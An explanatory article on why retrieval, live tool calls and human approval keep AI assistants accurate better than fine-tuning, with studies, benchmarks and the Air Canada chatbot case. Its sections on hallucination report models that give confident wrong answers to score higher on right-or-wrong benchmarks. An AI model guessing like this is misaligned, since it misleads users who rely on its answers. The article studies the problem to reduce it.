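# Retrieval, Tool Permissions and Human Approval as Safeguards for Accuracy in AI Assistants, Compared with Post-Training Alone

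## Where the facts an assistant needs are kept

AI assistants are software products that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Shops, airlines and employers provide them to customers and staff, often without building the underlying technology themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the technology by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a customer service chatbot designed by one company that uses another company's language model to write its replies.

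People ask AI assistants about things that change or are private, such as a company's current rules or the status of their own order. Developers have two broad ways to get the answers right. They can train the model further, which changes the model itself, or they can build software around it. That software can search documents (retrieval), query live databases, check what the assistant may see and do, and require a person to approve a change before it takes effect. Which of these helps with a given question depends first on where the answer is stored.

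### Weights, training and the context window

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit in a network affects another, and together they determine what text the model produces for a given input. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The task is only to predict text, but predicting text about the world well requires learning a great deal about the world, and the model learns most of its facts at this stage.

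Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues training the model on chosen texts or question-answer pairs, while preference training and reinforcement learning reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. Much of this work concerns behaviour. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, says that pre-training on large datasets gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 language abilities, and that substantial post-training then aimed to make it an effective assistant.

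A model's weights stop changing when training stops, so every model has a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's specification page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists the cutoff as 30 April 2026. The cutoff for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* is June 2026, so its newest material was already two months old when the model was released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that a model may have no accurate information about anything after its cutoff. Developers do not repeat pre-training every time facts change. They can keep fine-tuning the model, which changes its weights, or connect it to external databases that supply recent facts as text and leave the weights unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both methods as current practice.

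That text goes into the context window, which is all the text a model can read at once. It includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software adds. Its size is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens and Claude Fable 5.1's holds about a million, enough for several long novels. Material in the window affects the current reply but does not change the model's weights.

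With that much room, a shop could paste its entire rulebook in front of every question. This is sensible for a short rulebook but gets expensive as the text grows. At OpenAI's list prices, a million tokens of background add about $20 to a single question, or about $2 if the same text is already in the system's cache. Someone also has to keep the pasted copy current. A customer database is unsuitable for pasting, whatever the price, because it changes all day and holds other people's details.

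### Tool calls

For such data developers use tool calls. The model writes a request, ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back as text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's question, with a list of the tools on offer and the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model replies with a call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to use.
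3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call.

When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model produces a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application fetches the reading, say 25 degrees, and the model turns it into a sentence. The model never contacts the weather service itself. It produces text that proposes an action, and the company's own code decides what happens next. Permission checks and human approval can be added after the model proposes the call and before the application fetches the reading.

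OpenAI's examples of useful tools include looking up a user's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. Each is presented as a name with a few inputs, but they carry very different risks. The lookup is a read-only query, while the refund is a write, which changes a record and in this case moves money.

These are reasons to distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A fault in either can cause a wrong answer, but further training changes only the model.

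### Four kinds of fact

The facts an assistant needs fall into four kinds, according to where the authoritative version sits.

| Kind of fact | A question to a shop's assistant | Where the answer sits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable public fact | How many centimetres are there in an inch? | Largely in the model's weights |
| Current external fact | Are the couriers on strike today? | The web |
| Internal policy | How long do members have to return goods? | The company's documents |
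| Database state | Has anyone refunded this order? | The system of record |

A closed-book answer, one that comes from the weights alone, is most likely to be right when it concerns a stable public fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how likely in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that do not change with time and asked 13 models ten questions about each. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts by that test.

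Recalling the facts was harder. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered correctly under two different wordings and also when the question was reversed (for example, both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). When they had to answer immediately, the same leading models failed this test for 25 to 33% of the facts. Writing out intermediate reasoning first let models recover 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. So a model may not reliably give a fact in its answer even if the fact is encoded in its weights and never changes. Developers are also likely to prioritise Wikipedia in training, so I expect models to do worse on facts from more obscure public sources.

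Looking up a fact can help even when it was in the model's training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models from scratch and then let them search a collection of documents. Searching only documents from the model's own training data gave 72 to 92% of the improvement that came from searching unseen documents. The models were tiny by commercial standards, with at most 3 billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. Singh and colleagues also note that facts stored in weights are expensive to update and difficult to trace to a source.

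Current external facts are public too, but they postdate the training cutoff or keep changing. The wording of a question often doesn't show whether it depends on such facts. "Who runs this company?" reads the same whether the chief executive took over twenty years ago or this week, and the model's weights may hold an answer that was correct last spring. Web search, which GPT-6 Astra supports as a tool, retrieves newer pages.

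Internal policies are kept in handbooks, help pages and staff memos. Some are private and never reach the model's developer. Others are on the open web, where a crawler may collect them. OpenAI's summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra names its crawler, GPTBot, and describes it as designed to respect the instructions that websites set for it. A return policy collected this way is a copy from the day of the crawler's visit. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) observes that retrieval has become the default for documents a vendor did not train on, but adds that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

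Database state is the narrowest kind of fact and the quickest to change. An order has one status at any moment, and the organisation treats one database, the system of record, as the authority on it. What the assistant should disclose also depends on who is asking. Anyone can see a return policy, but only the customer who placed an order and staff with a reason to look should see its contents.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

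*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot reply that contradicted the company's policy. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

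The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the same website, where the policy contradicted the chatbot and ruled out bereavement fares for requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought separate full-price tickets out and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the link had led to the right page.

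Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He also did not accept that the correct page excused the airline, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had not explained why they should have to check one against the other. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that what it told a customer was accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

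The case does not show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The reply could have been a language model's invention, an old policy that nobody had removed, or a line that an employee had typed into a script. The decision does establish that Air Canada had two versions of the same rule on its site at the same time, and that linking to the correct version did not make up for the incorrect one.

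### A refund request

Moffatt's claim depended on a single rule, but ordinary requests usually depend on several facts from different places. In an invented example, a shop accepted returns within 30 days of purchase until 1 November 2026, when it extended the window to 45 days for members only. A customer who bought something 34 days ago now asks the shop's assistant for a refund. The request is four days late under the old rule but on time under the new one if the customer is a member.

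A correct outcome depends on these things:

- the rule in force, including whether the 45 days apply to purchases from before 1 November, which the shop's policy documents should settle
- whom the rule covers, and therefore whether this customer is a member, which is a matter for the customer database
- the purchase date as it stands in the order record, since "34 days ago" is only the customer's recollection
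- whether the shop has already paid a refund on this order, perhaps an hour ago and over the telephone
- who may issue a refund: the assistant alone, the assistant with an employee's approval, or only a manager

A model with a training cutoff in April 2026 has none of this in its weights. At most, it may have the old 30-day rule, if the shop's returns page was public. If it then answered without looking up the current rule, it would refuse a refund to a member who is entitled to one. An assistant that finds the new rule but misses the words "members only" makes the opposite mistake and pays refunds to people who are owed nothing.

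Paying the refund is a write, and a wrong write harms accuracy because later queries return it as fact. If the assistant marks the order as refunded but no money goes out, the next employee or assistant to check the system of record will see "refunded" and repeat it to the customer in good faith.

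## Why fine-tuning cannot keep facts, policies and records up to date

The shop in the refund example could try to teach its assistant the new 45-day rule by fine-tuning the model on it. The model learned its existing facts through training, but training works much less well for one new rule than for the many facts in pre-training, because of what a single training step changes.

### What one training step does

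A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Suppose the training text reads "Members may return goods within 45 days." Before fine-tuning, the model might follow "Members may return goods within" with "30" at 80%, "45" at 5% and all other tokens at a combined 15%. The training algorithm measures the model's error as the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Here p is 0.05, so the loss is about 3.0, and it would be zero if p were 1.

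The algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.00001. At the last stage of the network, each candidate token has a score that the model converts into a probability. The gradient for the correct token's score is its probability minus 1, and for any other token it is the probability itself. So this step pushes the score for "45" up with a strength of 0.95 and the score for "30" down with a strength of 0.80.

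That makes "45" more likely after those particular words. The model has no "return window" entry where the algorithm could replace one number with another. The weights it changes also help produce text on other subjects, and the change affects a differently worded sentence only to the extent that the network processes the two sentences similarly. Customers rarely use the handbook's wording. One might write "I bought these boots 34 days ago, is it too late?", and a correct reply may not contain the number 45.

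Repeating the sentence doesn't solve this, because the model can reproduce the words without being able to use the fact in them. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, point to the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They conclude that "mere memorization of sentences does not entail knowledge of their content". Pre-training largely avoids the problem for well-known facts because they appear on the web in many different wordings, whereas a shop's return rule may appear in only one or two. Training on question-answer pairs may not solve the problem either. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2, a model from 2023, did not reliably reason about new material after such fine-tuning.

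### The cost to facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at old ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. It used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 attempts per question and more than 15 million overall. They labelled a fact Unknown if every attempt was wrong and Known if any attempt was right, then graded the Known facts by how often the most likely answer was correct. By this test, 36% of the facts were Unknown and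 24% were HighlyKnown, meaning that the most likely answer was right every time.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions that did not appear in training. The scores therefore reflected how well the models could still use what they had learned in pre-training, rather than whether they had learned the new facts.

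The model fitted Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the Known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The researchers kept going to 50 passes, by which point the model gave the right answer to every training question. As it absorbed the Unknown facts, its test accuracy fell:

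- When half the training examples were Unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8%.
- When all of them were Unknown, it dropped from 37.5% to 25.8%.
- In that all-Unknown run, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A simple linear formula described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

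So each Unknown example the model learned lowered accuracy about as much as a Known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training, though the coefficient there was smaller, at −3.0. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to wrong answers about who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general tendency to give answers that its own knowledge does not support.

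Stopping training early avoids most of the damage and works well for teaching a tone or an answer format, but it is little help for adding facts, because training ends before the model has learned most of them.

The experiment covered one model and only short answers, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies in which fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know also increased invention in long-form text. Still, the damage now looks more avoidable than it did in 2024. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a main cause is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. The more these representations overlap, the more the model forgets. The same paper tests a remedy called self-distillation, which trains the model on the new material while keeping its outputs close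 to what they were before. The model trained this way learned the new facts and kept the old ones.

Company policies seem hard to update through fine-tuning, because a shop's rules on returns, exchanges and warranties share most of their vocabulary, and the shop wants to change one of them without changing the others.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons of continued training and retrieval. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training cutoffs of the three small models they tested. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% correctly without extra training or retrieval. Continued training on the relevant Wikipedia text raised its score to 50.4%, and adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. With retrieval and no extra training, it scored 87.5%.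 Continued training without paraphrases lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

That test favoured retrieval because every question came from a specific passage in the collection, whereas customers' questions rarely match one passage so neatly.

A newer comparison appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about events of 2024 that require combining several pieces of information. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text.) Each model had about 7 billion weights and training data that ended before 2024. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly; guessing would score 0.25.

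| Model | No added knowledge | Continued training on event texts | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.813 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.278 | 0.329 | 0.672 | 0.832 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 0.326 | 0.392 | 0.753 | 0.884 |

Continued training on the texts raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points, much as in the older study. Retrieval more than doubled accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning on questions with their correct answers beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points.

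The way Yang and colleagues made the questions largely explains this. They cut the event descriptions into 200-token pieces and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every piece. They used the DeepSeek-R1 questions for training and the GPT-4 questions for testing, so the fine-tuned models had already practiced for 20 rounds on questions about the passages the test covered. The result still suggests that a small model can learn a good deal from a set of documents if somebody first writes exam questions about every part of them, and much more than it learns from the documents alone.

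It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the events. The fine-tuned models chose answers through a classifier with one output for each of the four options, which Yang and colleagues trained on that choice. The retrieval models had no such training and got three worked examples in the prompt. Some of the gap may come from practice with the format, or from clues in the way language models write wrong options. Yang and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning can mix up learning facts with learning the patterns of a task. Training on questions about half the events and testing on the other half would have separated the two, since any gain on unseen events would have to come from test-taking skill.

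For a deployed assistant, the bigger limitation is that the training questions covered the same events as the test. The score of 0.88 therefore doesn't measure how well the model would answer questions about something that happened a week after training ended. A retrieval system can use a page about that event as soon as someone adds the page to the collection.

### Thousands of rewrites

The strongest argument for training facts into a model is that it learns them better when they are paraphrased. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. If a model can use a fact only after seeing it in many wordings, another language model can write them.

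In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on 117 news articles that were too recent for it to have seen. Training on the articles alone brought a modest gain. They then had a language model rewrite each article up to 40 times in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, and as questions and answers. With all four styles, the trained model did about as well as one that retrieved the whole article. Without the question-and-answer style, it did only about as well as one that retrieved short excerpts. The lower result may be more reliable, because GPT-4o wrote the test questions and many of the rewrites, and some of the questions in its rewrites may have resembled those in the test.

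The researchers also ran seven tests unrelated to the news. Scores rose at first but tended to fall as the amount of training text grew. Retrieval did even worse than most of the training methods because the researchers put news text in front of every unrelated question. A real system could avoid much of that problem by searching only when a question requires it.

A year later Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, took the approach much further. They used seven fixed prompts to turn each of 200 short Wikipedia passages into up to 3,200 new texts, including explanations of key concepts, case studies, discussions between two readers and lessons in a teacher's voice. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the results. Its accuracy on questions about the passages, without access to them, rose from 31.31% to 91.27%, nearly matching the 91.38% the same model scored when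 given the passages. Tang and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Active Reading, which let small models do better on one set of Wikipedia questions than models that had the full text.

This took 120 million tokens of synthetic text, 4,000 times the length of the originals. That is roughly 600,000 tokens of training text for each passage of about 150 tokens, the length of a short policy paragraph. Accuracy had already reached 87.68% with 22 million tokens, so the last 3.6 points took nearly 100 million more.

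Longer documents were harder to learn. For 265 passages that averaged 5,000 tokens, Tang and colleagues trained a different model on 455 million tokens and raised its accuracy from 39.27% to only 57.03%. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), which aims to find a training recipe that beats retrieval, tested four earlier recipes with up to 700 million tokens, and none beat retrieval.

Whether training a text into a model is worthwhile depends mostly on how long the text will stay true. The manual for a discontinued product will not change again, so a company might reasonably train it into a model that must work offline. A return rule that changed in November may change again in January, and each time the shop would have to generate the rewrites, train the model and check that the model still gave its other rules correctly. These experiments also tested adding new material, which is easier than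 replacing a rule the model has already learned. Tang and colleagues describe their method as a complement to retrieval and list rapidly evolving knowledge among the harder cases they did not cover.

### Tax and benefit rules from memory

Current models know a good deal of public policy without any special effort by the organisation that deploys them. *PolicyBench* (2026), from PolicyEngine, which makes software for calculating taxes and benefits, tests this knowledge in 46 models. Each model works out 18 results for each of 100 American households under the 2026 rules, including federal and state taxes, credits and eligibility for benefits.

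The models could not look the rules up, so this test does measure stored knowledge. PolicyEngine describes the condition as "AI alone", with models using only their training knowledge, and the only tool it mentions sets the format of the answer. In the results of 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol exactly matched the reference value 95.0% of the time, at a cost of under three cents per household. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so 93.7% of the time. The reference values come from PolicyEngine's own software, not from a tax office, so some of the remaining mismatches may not be the models' mistakes.

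These scores are impressive, and models have improved quickly. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the models of the time got fewer than a third of simplified federal tax returns right, though the two tests' figures are not directly comparable. Some of the improvement comes from better calculation. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% on PolicyBench when the answer format switched off its extended reasoning and 90.0% when it could reason first. Both runs used the same weights, and so the same stored rules.

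Reference text helps even with tax rules, which are unusually well suited to answers from memory because they are public, widely written about, and mostly fixed for a year. In a tax-filing benchmark by DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, access to Internal Revenue Service documents raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

Scores are much lower where the rules are local. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers SNAP, the American food assistance programme, which states run and in some places counties. Its questions are the sort that an applicant or recipient would ask, and policy experts checked the criteria for a good answer. In a study that Vals AI published in June, the average pass rates were:

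| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Model can ask follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

The experts found that models struggled with particular local offices' procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview, and with some recent rule changes, such as changes to immigrants' eligibility. GPT-6 Sol, the leader on PolicyBench, scored 56.6% on this benchmark in October even with web search and follow-up questions. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so the gap between 95% and 57% is only a rough comparison. Still, a shop's internal rules are much more like a county office's procedures than like federal income tax rules.

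The table also shows the limits of retrieval, since web search alone added only 4.5 points. Follow-up questions helped far more, presumably because many answers depended on the applicant's circumstances, which a web search couldn't find. Models also can't find a procedure that an office has never put online.

### How often a copy is out of date

Even if fine-tuning had none of these difficulties and gave a model perfect knowledge of every fact on the day of training, the model would still hold a copy that would become outdated as the facts changed.

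The average share of time for which it is wrong follows from two numbers. Let a fact change at random moments at an average rate of λ per day, and let the developer refresh the copy every T days. The chance that the fact has not changed by t days after a refresh is e^(−λt), so the chance that the copy is out of date by then is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the stale share:

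stale share = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a price changes every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. If the developer retrains the model every 90 days, λT is 3 and the stale share is 1 − (1 − 0.050)/3, or about 68%, so a customer who asks at a random moment will get an old price about two times in three. If the company instead keeps prices in a search index and rebuilds it every night, λT is 1/30 and the stale share falls to about 1.6%.

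The formula gives very different results depending on how quickly a fact changes. In the last row, the assistant queries the database directly and uses the value a minute later.

| How the assistant gets the fact | A policy that changes once a year | A price that changes every 30 days | An order status that changes every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining every 90 days | 11% | 68% | 99% |
| Retraining every 30 days | 4% | 37% | 98% |
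| Retraining every week | 1% | 11% | 93% |
| Nightly copy in an index | 0.1% | 1.6% | 57% |
| Live read, one minute old | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

Regular retraining would keep the model reasonably current on a policy that changes once a year, if the training itself worked. But even a nightly copy of an order status is wrong more than half the time, so the assistant has to read the live record.

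The formula assumes that changes come at random and that a fact never returns to an earlier value. Many policies change on dates that the company sets in advance, and a developer who retrains on exactly those dates will beat the figures in the table. Delay works in the other direction. If it takes D days to prepare, test and release each new version of the model, the stale share becomes

1 − e^(−λD) · (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

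With a delay of one week, the 68% rises to 75%. The figure for the nightly index is optimistic too, because it holds only if each rebuild removes the old document as well as adding the new one.

### Limits that better training would not remove

Training may become cheap enough for a company to repeat every night. The model would then be at least as current as an index updated nightly, but it would still lack several things a business needs from its records.

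A fine-tuned model cannot show the source of a fact, because its weights contain no record of which document supplied it. The model can write "according to section 4 of the returns policy", but it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its answer, and section 4 may be about something else. An employee who wants to check the reply has to find the policy herself. Software that retrieves a passage can display it next to the answer.

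Deletion is another problem. If a customer asks the shop to erase her details, an administrator can delete the database row and confirm that it is gone, but nobody can do the same with a model's weights. Further training may stop the model from outputting her address, but that is poor evidence that the weights no longer encode it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models could often use reasoning to recover facts that they had failed to recall directly. The dependable method is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on her details and retrain it without them.

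Model weights also have no access controls. Every user gets the same weights, so anyone who finds the right prompt might be able to extract a salary table from the fine-tuning data. The company could train a separate model for each level of access, but if staff can belong to any combination of ten groups, it would have 1,024 combinations to cover.

Some records change by the second, as when a courier scans a parcel, an employee refunds an order by phone, or a customer cancels in another browser window. Fine-tuning can teach a model to look up the order or admit that it doesn't know, but it can't supply the current status. If a shop had a million open orders and each needed as much training text as one of the passages used by Tang and colleagues, training on a single snapshot of those orders would take 600 billion tokens, and the snapshot would be out of date after the next parcel scan.

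## What post-training does for accuracy

Post-training is much better at teaching habits than at teaching facts. A habit such as "look up the order before answering a question about it" applies to every order, so practice with one order prepares the model for the next.

In the refund example, the assistant has to recognise that it doesn't know the actual purchase date, decide to look it up, and write a tool call with the correct order number. It then has to apply the 45-day rule in the shop's documents, even if its weights hold the old 30-day rule. Post-training can make the assistant better at each of these steps.

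Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model more accurate. The model writes several replies to a question, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends heavily on the scoring, and the model can learn to guess if the scoring is badly chosen.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, to both pretraining and post-training.

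In pre-training, a model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur constantly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can only know the date if it has seen it. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training data mentions each of them many times. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. The proof builds on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen.

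Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to do so because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they tend to select models that guess.

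OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

These tests reward guessing as a matter of simple arithmetic. It is harder to say how much of models' guessing comes from the tests, because developers also have private evaluations and can choose their own training rewards. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its slightly lower accuracy, so public scores clearly aren't the only factor in its decisions.

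### The confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. They start from a confidence threshold t, above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

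This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from giving it, so it should decline. At 80%, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the 60% answer would be worth 0.6 points on average.

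A developer can use the same formula as a reward in training and set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do. A shop might accept 75% confidence when its assistant recommends boots for wet weather, but require far more before the assistant tells a customer she has no right to a refund.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a simple way to reduce guessing on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the total, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. An ordinary leaderboard, which counts only correct answers, would show a seven-point drop, but with a one-point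 penalty for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The method changed no weights, so GPT-5 must already have had some usable information about which of its answers were doubtful. Telling it how the test would score errors also raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the double-checking. But such instructions were not enough when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the double-checking, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at those penalties and would have done better by declining every question. An assistant told to answer only when it is 90% sure may therefore be right less than 90% of the time.

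### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. It is closed-book, so it measures both what a model has stored and whether the model detects gaps in that knowledge.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent drew facts from authoritative sources and turned them into questions with short, exact answers. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of a particular source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

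The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then labels each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the three measures are:

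- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. A model that knows a lot can have a high rate while making few mistakes overall.

The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so a program that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025 that score would have ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which calls the index the "Net Score", with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. It therefore answered 12% of questions wrongly (79 − 67), and the other 9% were abstentions or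 partly correct answers.

The same definitions give approximate shares for some of the 2025 models. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% |
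| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The two years' figures are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows.

Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from broader knowledge. When Fable 5.2 did not have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time, a higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier. However, the questions it misses may be harder to recognise as gaps in its knowledge, since it now answers most of the others correctly.

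Other models abstain far more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have hallucination rates of 4%, so a model can avoid nearly all wrong guesses on this test. But a low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that never answered would score 0%.

The index also subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 90%, each error would subtract nine points, and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per hundred questions. The model might abstain more if its instructions stated the higher penalty, and these questions are much harder than most customers' questions. Still, a business for which mistakes are expensive could reasonably prefer a model that makes fewer of them, even if its index is lower.

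When an assistant can look things up, recognising a gap in its knowledge is often more useful than answering from memory. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have relatively little knowledge but guess less, may suit systems that rely on tools.

### When an input is missing

An assistant can also lack information because of a technical failure, such as a search that times out or an attachment that doesn't load. The model should then tell the user. Researchers can test whether it does by removing something the task requires.

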